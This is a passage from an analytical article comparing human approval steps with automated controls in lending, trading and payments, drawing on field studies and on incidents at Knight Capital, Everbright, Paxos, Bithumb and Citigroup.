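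The software's advantage in profit was 4.1 percentage points in the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points in the quarter with the highest. The advantage also grew with a loan's complexity, which Jansen and colleagues measured by how far off a forecast of default was likely to be. These results go against the common view that firms should automate simple cases and leave the hard ones to people. An underwriter has to weigh income, debts, past bankruptcies and the car's resale value together, and an equation does that more consistently.

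Conflicts of interest also contributed. According to Indarte, underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A low interest rate made the dealer more likely to accept the offer, so an underwriter could gain by charging less than the risk justified.

The clearest evidence comes from a company rule that high-risk borrowers needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters made an unusually large number of loans just below that limit, often to riskier people. On those loans, the software's profit advantage was 7.5 percentage points, almost three times its average.

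This is a warning for firms that require approval only for exceptions. People who prepare transactions can see from a threshold exactly how to avoid review, and those paid per transaction have a reason to do so. The bank officers behaved in much the same way when they inflated the parts of a credit rating that approvers rarely corrected. Software can also get round a limit if its designers reward it for volume, but this program earned no commission.

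Indarte suspects that the two explanations overlap, because complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. Replacing underwriters who were paid this way and worked from these guidelines raised profits, but the comparison doesn't show how salaried underwriters would have done.

### Lenders who could adjust the model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment that more directly addressed whether a person should be able to overrule a machine. They worked with Credit2B, a company whose model recommends a credit limit for each of a supplier's business customers. A supplier that delivers goods today and accepts payment next month is lending money.

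The experiment covered 428 of these suppliers. At the end of November 2018, a random half got an on-screen slider that let staff raise or lower the recommended limit. Staff were instructed to use it to apply their expertise and private information. The other half still saw a fixed number.

Suppliers with the slider deviated from the model's recommendations 18% more than the others did. They did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and shifted credit toward customers the model rated as riskier.

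Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more for suppliers with the slider. These suppliers also sent fewer debts to collection agencies. Costello and colleagues count a payment as a default even if it is only a day late, so the figure is not comparable with the default rate on car loans.

All of the improvement came from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn page. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or other private ones. This is probably because the model had little information about the most obscure customers, while the supplier's staff dealt with them regularly. Staff were also more likely to have written comments about customers whose limits they changed a lot. By contrast, people in Sele and Chugunova's laboratory experiment had only the information the model had, and their adjustments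 did not help.

In one group, where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results than those without it. Their staff may have offered generous credit to win business, much as the underwriters offered cheap car loans. Unlike the underwriters' employer, the suppliers may have gained from this, since their orders grew by 68% more than those of suppliers without the slider. Costello and colleagues could not match orders to individual customers, so it is unknown whether the extra sales covered the cost of the late payments.

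People also influenced credit decisions in the control group. Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers gave differed from the software's recommendation by an average of 62%. Some firms required a senior manager's approval for staff to depart from the recommendation. Because moving the slider also changed the official credit report, staff at those firms may have been able to skip that approval. If so, the experiment removed an approval step for some human decisions, and results improved on average.

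Two months is a short time to judge credit, and Costello and colleagues did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The finding about obscure companies makes sense, but I would want it repeated before relying on the 13% figure.

### When the New York trading floor closed

In early 2020 the New York Stock Exchange was the only one of 13 registered US stock exchanges where people still traded on a floor. It closed the floor on 23 March because of COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor*, floor brokers, who carry out orders for clients, could no longer execute trades. Designated market makers, the firms responsible for keeping trading in particular shares orderly, carried on remotely.

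Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, measured the effect by comparing New York stocks with similar ones on Nasdaq, an exchange with no floor. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which subtracts the change in the Nasdaq stocks from the change in the New York stocks. Spreads widened and pricing errors grew in the New York stocks relative to the Nasdaq stocks. The University at Buffalo School of Management reported in *Not so fast, robots* (2023) that pricing errors increased by 2–6%.

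As in the market experiments, a pricing error is a gap between price and value, though the value of a real share can only be estimated. A gap of ten cents before the closure would have grown to between 10.2 and 10.6 cents. Every trade could still have been what the buyer and seller intended, so the result does not measure how often people or programs sent wrong orders.

The pandemic makes even this small change hard to interpret. Kolchin, in *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, reports that average spreads rose by 53% amid the COVID-19 turmoil. Comparing the two exchanges removes that effect only if the pandemic affected their stocks equally. It may have affected them differently, because New York lists more banks and oil companies and Nasdaq lists more technology firms. Matching similar stocks helps, but a slight mismatch could produce a difference of a few percent.

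The exchange reopened the floor in stages, which gave Brogaard and colleagues two more comparisons. On 26 May some floor brokers returned, while market makers stayed remote and the opening and closing auctions remained electronic, according to NYSE (2020). On 17 June some market makers returned to trade manually and run auctions, but they could not accept spoken bids and offers, according to Markets Media's *NYSE Trading Floor Opens Second Phase On June 17* (2020). Because each stage restored different people and different kinds of contact, comparing the stages can help separate the floor's effect from a general calming of the market. Brogaard and colleagues conclude that people who meet in person exchange valuable information that algorithms lack.

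Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the closing auction, which sets each share's final price of the day, worked better without the floor. Ordinary traders had to send most auction orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could add or cancel special orders until ten seconds before 4:00 p.m. This made the exchange's early estimates of the closing price unreliable.

During the closure, the gap between the 3:55 estimate and the final price shrank by about 31%. By 3:55, the exchange had matched 84% of the auction's eventual volume, up from 56%. No similar change occurred at Nasdaq, and the improvement disappeared when the brokers returned.

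These results seem to conflict with the 2020 draft by Brogaard and colleagues, which, as quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, found the floor most useful around the opening and closing auctions, but the two papers measured different things. Trading near the close could have become more expensive while the early estimates became more accurate. Hu and Murphy's result also concerns a privilege under the exchange's rules, the right to change orders late. A computer program with the same right could have made the estimates just as unreliable.

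### What people knew that the software didn't

People improved the results where they had information the automated system lacked. The suppliers' staff knew their small customers, and floor brokers could learn from one another who wanted to trade. People did worse where they had the same information as the system and a reason to close the deal. The car-loan underwriters worked mostly from the same application as the software, and although dealers sometimes told them more, dealers wanted the loans to go through.

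Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a single company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when they used soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

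In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate decisions when researchers encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically.

This suggests asking what a payments approver can find out that the software can't. Phoning a supplier about a new bank account brings in new information, but rereading the same screen doesn't, and software could do it more cheaply.

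### Adding a name check to payments

Good field data on removing a check on payments are hard to find, but Britain has data on adding one. Confirmation of Payee compares the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if they don't match, but the payer can still go ahead. Britain's six largest banking groups introduced it in 2020 under orders from the regulator.

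In the first full year, the value of payments that these six banks' customers accidentally sent to the wrong account fell by 35%, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022). The total value of payments on the UK's instant payment network grew by 24% between 2020 and 2021. If the six banks' payments grew at the same rate, the share sent to the wrong account fell by nearly half.

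*Shaping payments in Australia* (Pay.UK, 2025) reports that claims for payments to an incorrect account, as a share of all payments on the network, have fallen 59% since the launch. Pay.UK runs the service and has an interest in its success, and neither figure has a comparison group. Still, both figures count errors that got past the payer, so the counts don't rely on the check itself to record errors. The drop is plausible because a mistyped account number usually leads to an account in someone else's name.

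The check was less effective against fraud. The regulator looked at scams in which the victim sends money to an account that doesn't belong to the person they meant to pay. It compared scam payments from the third quarter of 2020 onward that the six banks sent to firms with the check against those they sent to firms without it.

| Measured up to | Change in value of scams | Change in number of scams |
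|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | No discernible effect | No discernible effect |

Even the early gains may be overstated. The regulator saw signs that fraudsters were moving to firms without the check, which makes the check look more effective than it is. For example, if firms with and without the check each receive 100 scam payments, and ten then move to the firms without it, the counts become 90 and 110. The check appears to have reduced scam payments by 18%, although the total hasn't changed.

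Unlike typing mistakes, fraud changes in response to a new check. Some banks told the regulator that fraudsters had learned to persuade victims to ignore the warning. If a firm removes a payment check, fraud could rise only slightly at first, then more once criminals notice.

The regulator estimated that extending the check to about 400 smaller firms would cost roughly £20 million a year. It expected the extension to prevent £6.5–19 million of scams and about £2 million of misdirected payments. It went ahead because it considered the scam estimate too low and also valued benefits it could not price, such as less distress for victims.

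Europe's rules on strong customer authentication, which require payers to prove their identity in two ways, offer a rougher comparison. The EU's banking regulator reports that payments with this step generally had less fraud, especially card payments (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the step. But payments to unfamiliar foreign sellers are riskier anyway, so authentication can't explain the whole difference.

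The benefit of authentication was less clear for bank transfers. Banks can skip it for payments they consider safe, so the payments that are checked are riskier, which makes the check look less effective. Fraud rates also differ widely between types of exemption. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports extremely low fraud in payments that companies sent through secure corporate systems, but higher rates in some payments to recipients the customer had marked as trusted.

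Authentication confirms who is paying but doesn't check whether the payment is a good idea. Fraud on bank transfers cost €2.2 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85% of the losses, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments themselves.

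## Incidents in which no second person had to approve the transaction

The field comparisons covered ordinary business. The main evidence on rare, very expensive faults comes from regulators' and companies' accounts of individual incidents. In each of the five cases below, a transaction or a software change went ahead, or seems to have gone ahead, without a second person's approval.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

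Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of old code on its servers. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If Power Peg was switched on after that, it would keep sending child orders long after the customer's order was complete.

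In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

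The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when one of Knight's systems began sending staff e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

At the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up in an account that Knight used partly for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

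Technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started on those as well.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering over 397 million shares. In its press release, the SEC (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, not completed trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got distorted prices too.

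Knight's loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, but only about $115 a trade. Because the rate was an average and Knight knew its final loss only after closing its positions, stopping halfway wouldn't have saved exactly half.

### Which person could have stopped it

Approving the 212 customer orders would not have caught the error, because those orders were correct. Approving each child order at ten seconds apiece would have required about 15,000 people to keep up with the program, and a $115 loss on a single trade would not have looked serious. If one clerk had to approve every order at that speed, only 270 would have gone out in 45 minutes, for a loss of about $31,000, but a broker with a tenth of the US market can't operate at six orders a minute.

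A check of the software installation is much more promising. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. Checkers in the laboratory experiments often had nothing to compare their work with, but here a person or a program could have compared eight servers that were supposed to hold the same code.

Having a second technician check the release would also have been cheap. If a firm pays a technician $200,000 a year to check every release, and the technician never misses anything, preventing one loss like Knight's every 2,300 years covers the salary. A technician who catches only 14% of bad releases is still worth the salary if a loss like Knight's would otherwise happen about once every 320 years. Because one release controls millions of orders, even a slow check costs almost nothing per order.

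Someone with the authority to halt trading could have limited the damage. At the average rate of loss, stopping after five minutes would have kept the total to around $51 million. Knight had people watching the positions but no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff tried to repair it first, which is understandable when disconnecting it would also stop customers' trades.

An automatic halt would have been far quicker. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Those positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have stopped the program almost at once. A limit that low might have stopped legitimate trading on a busy day, but even a $200 million limit would have been reached in less than a minute and a half.

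Knight already had this kind of automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups. It also limited the price of each order to within 9.5% of the market price, but the limit didn't apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the open for the opening auction.

### Everbright Securities

A year later, on 16 August 2013, a trading program at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities sent the Shanghai Stock Exchange orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares, which Beijing Review (2013) put at $3.71 billion. Orders worth about 7.27 billion yuan went through. According to China Daily (2013), the main Shanghai index jumped 5.96% within three minutes, which led many investors to buy shares.

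Chen (2013) reported in *Error costs Everbright millions* that Everbright had begun designing the program only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. China's securities regulator blamed insufficient testing and found that the department running the program had never been part of the firm's risk control system. WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe* quotes the regulator on the immediate cause, "program call errors and quota control failure". The program's spending limit had therefore failed, and the firm had no second limit as a backup.

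The regulator blamed faulty design, "not human error." That is true of the orders, which nobody typed, but people had decided to run a barely tested program outside the firm's controls. A second person could have questioned that decision at any time in the preceding weeks.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* shows that even quick detection can come too late to stop mistaken orders. The orders started at about 11:05. The exchange's staff traced them to Everbright at 11:06 and phoned the firm at 11:07, but the buying was already over. The managers they reached were out of the office or didn't know what had happened. Everbright called back at noon to say that something might be wrong with its trading system, and it told the public at 2:19 p.m.

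A person at the exchange who had to approve each of Everbright's orders would probably have approved them all. The orders ranged from 100 to 996,900 shares and all complied with the exchange's rules, and only Everbright could have checked them against what it intended to buy. The exchange explained that a wrong price is fairly easy to spot, but that an outsider can't easily tell a mistaken quantity from an intentional large purchase.

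The exchange did not check whether buyers could pay, either. It left that to brokers and the banks that hold investors' money. When a broker traded for itself, the main protection against overspending was its own controls, which in this case had failed.

The exchange's monitoring system produced more than 100 alerts on an average day, and staff passed on nearly 1,000 a year for investigation, or roughly 4% assuming about 240 trading days a year. The exchange's staff evidently read the alerts, unlike Knight's staff, but anyone who could halt trading because of an alert would have to correctly pick out the few that mattered.

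### A change that nobody authorised

Checking software before it goes live does little good if someone can alter it afterwards. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC criminal actions have not gone away* (2025) describes charges against Wu, who worked on trading models at the hedge fund Two Sigma. According to the indictment, Wu changed the models' parameters without authorisation and, after the firm discovered this, made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. Two Sigma fired Wu in 2024, and prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering in September 2025.

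If the charges are right, Wu needed permission to change the models and acted without it, so the control existed but was bypassed. A rule that a second person must approve changes restrains only people who intend to follow it, unless the software refuses each change until the second person signs in. The second round of changes is more worrying for a firm because it suggests that Wu could still edit the models after people at the firm knew about the first round.

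The resulting trades may look normal. A reviewer would see the model's recommendations but would need to know the correct ones to object.

### The right number in the wrong unit

The two most recent cases involve cryptocurrency companies, and both seem to have started with a person entering an amount.

Paxos issues PYUSD, a digital token for the payments company PayPal that is supposed to be worth one dollar. It creates ("mints") tokens when customers deposit dollars and destroys ("burns") them when customers withdraw. In October 2025 Paxos minted 300 trillion tokens by mistake. American Banker's *Paxos mints, burns $300 trillion in PayPal stablecoin error* notes that $300 trillion is more than double the world's annual economic output.

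The probable explanation is a decimal error. According to DL News, the same Paxos wallet had burned 300 million tokens just beforehand, and after burning the 300 trillion it minted 300 million, presumably the intended amount. The mistaken amount was exactly one million times larger. Falk points out in *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted* that the blockchain records each PYUSD as 1,000,000 small units. If an employee converted the amount into small units and the software then converted it again, the result would be 300 trillion. Paxos has described the cause only as "an internal technical error".

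The token's contract had no cap on how much Paxos could mint and didn't require a second signature for large amounts. Paxos may have had an internal approval step, in which case someone approved the mistake, but it hasn't said so. A cap would have been easy to set. The four other addresses that had minted PYUSD had created about 6.4 billion in total, and a cap of ten times that amount would have blocked the 300 trillion.

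On 6 February 2026, Bithumb, South Korea's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, tried to give 249 customers a total of 620,000 won (about $420) as a promotion. An employee chose bitcoin instead of won as the unit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. The customers' accounts then showed 620,000 bitcoin, worth about $41 billion and more than 14 times what the exchange held for itself and its customers.

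Bithumb is the only firm in the five cases known to have lost an approval step it once had. Its chief executive told parliament that the company had previously required several approvals for such payments, but that the requirement was left out during a systems upgrade, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). *Bithumb ‘ghost coin’ incident happened two more times* (Kim, 2026) reports that only an employee at assistant-manager level approved the payout. Bithumb's own notice, *We will take full responsibility for this incident through to the end*, describes the two-stage process as "partially omitted".

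The second approval disappeared in a software upgrade, and nobody seems to have decided that it was unnecessary. The regulators' inspections in the preceding years missed the weakness. A firm could therefore lack an approval step that its managers believe it still has. The only reliable way to find out is to send a test payment that the step should stop.

A second approver would have had a good chance of noticing a $41 billion payment if the screen had shown its value. If the screen had shown only the amounts and the unit, the numbers would have matched the promotion's plan, and an approver who compared only the numbers would have approved the payment. An automatic rule against paying out more bitcoin than the exchange holds doesn't depend on a person noticing the error. Upbit, a rival exchange, has had such a rule since 2017, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Bithumb mistakenly records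 620,000 bitcoin token payout, exposes internal structural flaws* (2026).

Bithumb made the payout at about 7 p.m., noticed the mistake at 7:20 and reportedly suspended trading about 15 minutes later. During those 15 minutes, the price of bitcoin on the exchange dropped to about 81 million won, roughly 17% below its value before the mistake, as recipients sold. Bithumb promised to compensate customers who had sold at low prices between 7:30 and 7:45, after it had noticed the error.

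### What the firms could take back

| | Second approval | From first error to stop | What the firm reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | None for software releases | About 45 minutes | Nothing directly; it had to trade its way out |
| Everbright | None known; unit outside risk controls | About 2 minutes | No trades |
| Paxos | None in the token's contract; internal steps unknown | About 22 minutes | Everything |
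| Bithumb | Lost during a system upgrade | About 35 minutes | 99.7% before any sale, then most of the rest |

The largest error by far, Paxos's, cost customers nothing because the tokens never left the company's own wallets. Most of the bitcoin that Bithumb credited by mistake likewise existed only as entries in its own records, which it could correct. Bithumb recovered 93% of what recipients had sold, which left about 125 bitcoin outstanding, worth roughly $8 million at that day's price (Jin, 2026, *Bithumb’s Bitcoin blooper exposes structural weakness at crypto exchanges*). Compensation came to about 2.5 billion won, or $1.6 million (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

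Everbright's orders were tiny by comparison and lasted about two minutes, but other people had sold it the shares. The Shanghai exchange decided it couldn't cancel the trades, because Chinese law protects trades made under the exchange's rules and cancelling them would have hurt everyone who had sold at the higher prices.

An approval step is most useful when money or shares pass to someone else. Bithumb's customers could sell the bitcoin within minutes of receiving it, but the company compared its records with its holdings only once a day.

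### Limits in place of signatures

Regulators have mostly responded to automated trading by requiring automatic limits. In the US, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that systematically block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates.

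The rule lets a broker's controls approve orders without a person approving each one. The broker has to review those controls at least once a year, and the chief executive has to certify them.

The Market Access Rule had applied to Knight for more than a year by August 2012, but it did not prevent the incident that month. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the first case it brought under the rule. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the program that sent orders went wrong.

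The annual certification was also defective. It said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have said that the controls did comply. The chief executive signed it without noticing the mistake. He had received a report that contained a similar mistake and certifications from eight senior employees. People can evidently approve a system once a year without reading closely, just as they can approve a payment.

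In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to review their own controls in light of the case, including whether they could stop a system that was behaving abnormally.

Katten's *FCA Findings Following UK Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls* explains that Europe's main rules on algorithmic trading controls are in a 2017 EU regulation known in the industry as RTS 6. Britain applies them too. Besides limits on orders, RTS 6 requires firms to test a trading program before using it and to introduce it in a controlled way. Similar requirements would have obliged Knight and Everbright to do much of what they skipped.

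*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, examined how ten trading firms applied these rules. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many placed these controls on their internal servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

The weaknesses were mostly in the human work around those controls. Some firms had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures for testing and introducing programs. Some had not established who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff did not understand well how the controls worked. Some firms also tested their programs against too narrow a range of market conditions.

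The better firms had controls close to those Knight had lacked. Several business areas had to approve a program before it went live, and some firms required a senior manager to approve every later change, however small. Firms also sent small pilot trades first and scrutinised the results. The FCA required two of the ten firms to attest formally that they would make improvements, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

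The review relied on firms' self-assessments, documents and data, followed by meetings. It suggests that automatic limits are now standard at such firms and that approval of software changes is more uneven. It published no count of wrong orders, so it can't show how many errors the limits or the approvals prevent.

After Bithumb's mistake, South Korea required more automated checks and more human review. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) announced that exchanges would have to compare their records with their holdings every five minutes, and that a large mismatch would trigger an automatic kill switch. Software must block payouts whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. A third party must cross-check each manual entry, and larger amounts need more approvals.

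The extra signatures are practical for Korean exchanges because promotional payouts are occasional and an hour's delay harms nobody, but the automatic comparison is likely to matter more. On the evening of the mistake, a check every five minutes would have found the missing bitcoin by about 7:05, about 15 minutes before anyone at Bithumb noticed and 25 minutes before the sales it had to compensate.

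### The errors that never became incidents

Incident reports record failures of every kind of control but almost none of their successes. When a technician finds a server that did not receive new code and copies the code across, no regulator writes an order about it. Nobody can therefore calculate the share of errors that a control catches from these reports alone.

Many failures also never become public. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices. The details are in the SEC's order only because the much larger loss in Knight's collapse ten months later led to an investigation.

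The reports also rarely give the total number of transactions. Suppose that automated systems have five disasters in ten billion orders, while people who approve orders have one disaster in ten million. A list of incidents would then make automation look five times worse, although its rate of disasters is 200 times lower. The number of errors also depends on how they are counted. Because one software fault can repeat many times, the Knight incident could count as one error or as 4 million.

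Regulators write their reports knowing what went wrong. In July 2012, a second technician would have had no reason to think that checking the eighth server was more important than checking many other things. The SEC wrote only that such a check "could have" found the problem. A second signature also doesn't guarantee that an error will be caught. In 2022, a trader at Citigroup sent a huge mistaken order after dismissing warnings about it.

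None of the five cases compares the same firm's errors with and without an approval step. Bithumb comes closest, since it had the step and then lost it. Its chief executive also disclosed two earlier mistaken payouts, both very small and later recovered, but didn't say whether the second approval was still in place when they happened. Either the old process also let mistakes through, or the upgrade had already caused two errors before the one that drew wide attention.

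## Incidents in which people approved the error

An approval step stops a mistake only if the approver notices it. In three incidents at the US bank Citigroup, someone approved a mistaken transaction before it went through. In London in 2022, the only person asked to approve it was the trader who had made the mistake. In the other two incidents, colleagues also checked and approved the transaction.

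### A $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. Two regulators later fined the firm a total of about £62 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order passed through the firm's systems. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, adds the history of the controls.

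The order screen had one box for the dollar value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader mistakenly typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created orders worth $444 billion in 349 stocks.

The trader did check the size. One field normally showed the basket's value, which the software calculated by multiplying the units by the index price. That morning the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

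A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The most useful warning, for baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it read only "Wave notional cannot be found" ("wave notional" is the basket's total value).

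The last pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", showed that 291 orders remained, worth about $196 billion. The trader clicked OK.

| Layer | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares | 58 orders, $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Trader, at the list of warnings | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Trader, at the final confirmation | Nothing | $196 billion |
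| Missing data and closed markets | 7 orders, $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions once trading began | 242 orders, $163 billion | About $25 billion still able to trade |
| Trader, cancelling at 9:10 | Everything unsold | $1.4 billion already sold |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket, although $7 billion of those orders failed by luck, because of the holiday and missing data. The trading program also limited the damage because it was designed to spread its sales over the whole day. It sold about $100 million of shares a minute for just under 14 minutes. This was 0.3% of the mistaken basket and 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

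### Why the confirmation screen did not help

The confirmation screen was short and its total was correct. Neither regulator explains why the trader clicked OK, but the trader had already checked the value on an earlier screen and seen the expected number, so may have seen no reason to check further.

Traders on this desk were also used to dismissing pop-ups. In November 2020, according to the PRA, a trader closed the same kind of pop-up and sent orders with the wrong price limits. The trader said that people on the desk saw it frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. A few months earlier, the bank's auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft warnings in this system.

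The trader only had to confirm that the order should go ahead. If the trader had been required to type the intended value in dollars, software could have compared $58 million with $196 billion and blocked the order. Retyping the original entry, as ESMA suggests for soft warnings, might not have been enough, because the trader could have copied 58 million from the units box. The second entry has to come from the client's request, or at least from what the trader meant to do.

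A hard block on the total value would have stopped the order even if the trader had read nothing. Citigroup's New York desk had blocked oversized baskets since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. London had no such block until 11 days after the incident. A $4 billion limit was less than 1% of the mistaken trade but 69 times the intended one, so it would have left plenty of room for ordinary business.

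### Three people and the Revlon payment

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also repaid the rest of the loan, almost $900 million, with its own money. Some of the lenders refused to return the money, and Judge Jesse Furman described how the error happened in a February 2021 ruling.

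One group of lenders was exchanging its share of the loan for new debt. Citibank's loan software could process this only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying everyone. To keep the principal (the amount borrowed, without interest) inside the bank, staff had to send it to an internal "wash account". Under the bank's manual, they had to enter that account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund", but they entered it only in "principal".

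Citibank required three people to review such a payment. Two worked in India for Wipro, a contractor, and the third was a Citibank manager in Delaware.

| Person | What they had in front of them | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | The three fields, with the wash account entered under "principal" | Believed that one field was enough |
| Checker | The same entry, then a warning that money would leave the bank | Held the same belief, and expected the interest to leave |
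| Approver | An e-mail saying that the principal was going to the wash account | Held the same belief, and the e-mail matched the plan |

The warning did not give an amount, and it would have been equally true of the correct payment, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. Even reading it carefully would have given a checker no reason to stop. A checker would have been much less likely to approve the payment if the warning had included the amount, $900 million.

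All three people knew what the bank wanted to do but misunderstood how the software worked, so comparing the entry with the payment instructions could not reveal the mistake. When staff found the discrepancy the next morning, the manager at first thought the software had malfunctioned.

According to the law firm Choate (2022), lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, while others kept more than $500 million. Furman ruled that those who kept the money did not have to return it. He accepted that lenders could reasonably have thought the payment was deliberate, partly because such a large mistake by such a sophisticated bank was almost unheard of. An appeal court overturned his decision in September 2022, and Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

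Citigroup attributed the payment to employee error during a move to new loan software, according to *Citigroup is fined $400 million, must seek U.S. approval for deals* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). The $400 million fine came weeks later and was for long-standing weaknesses in the bank's controls, not for this payment alone.

### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The most detailed report is a Financial Times article that appeared in The Irish Times as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

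In mid-March the bank's sanctions screening had stopped four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's account in Brazil. Staff soon cleared them, but the payments stayed stuck in the system. The bank's technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount box on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't. (Adding 15 zeros to $280 would give far more than $81 trillion, so the zeros alone don't explain the exact figure.)

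A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the mistake and approved the transaction for processing the next morning. Ninety minutes after the bank posted the credit, a third employee noticed a problem with its account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later.

No money left the bank. Citigroup said that the entry was between two of its own ledger accounts and that its controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That is easy to believe because the sum was far larger than the bank's total assets, but it would be less reassuring for a mistake of $50 million, which a large bank could pay.

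The same month, an employee in Citigroup's wealth-management business pasted an account number into the dollar-amount box and almost moved about $6 billion to a customer's account, also in an internal transfer. Staff found the mistake on the next business day, according to *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025).

### Billion-dollar near misses

The Irish Times article also describes an internal Citigroup report on near misses, in which the bank processed the wrong amount but got the money back. The bank had 13 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2023 and 10 in 2024. With numbers this small, the drop could easily be due to chance.

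Former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses of this size were unusual in US banking. Banks don't have to report them, however, so nobody can compare Citigroup with its competitors.

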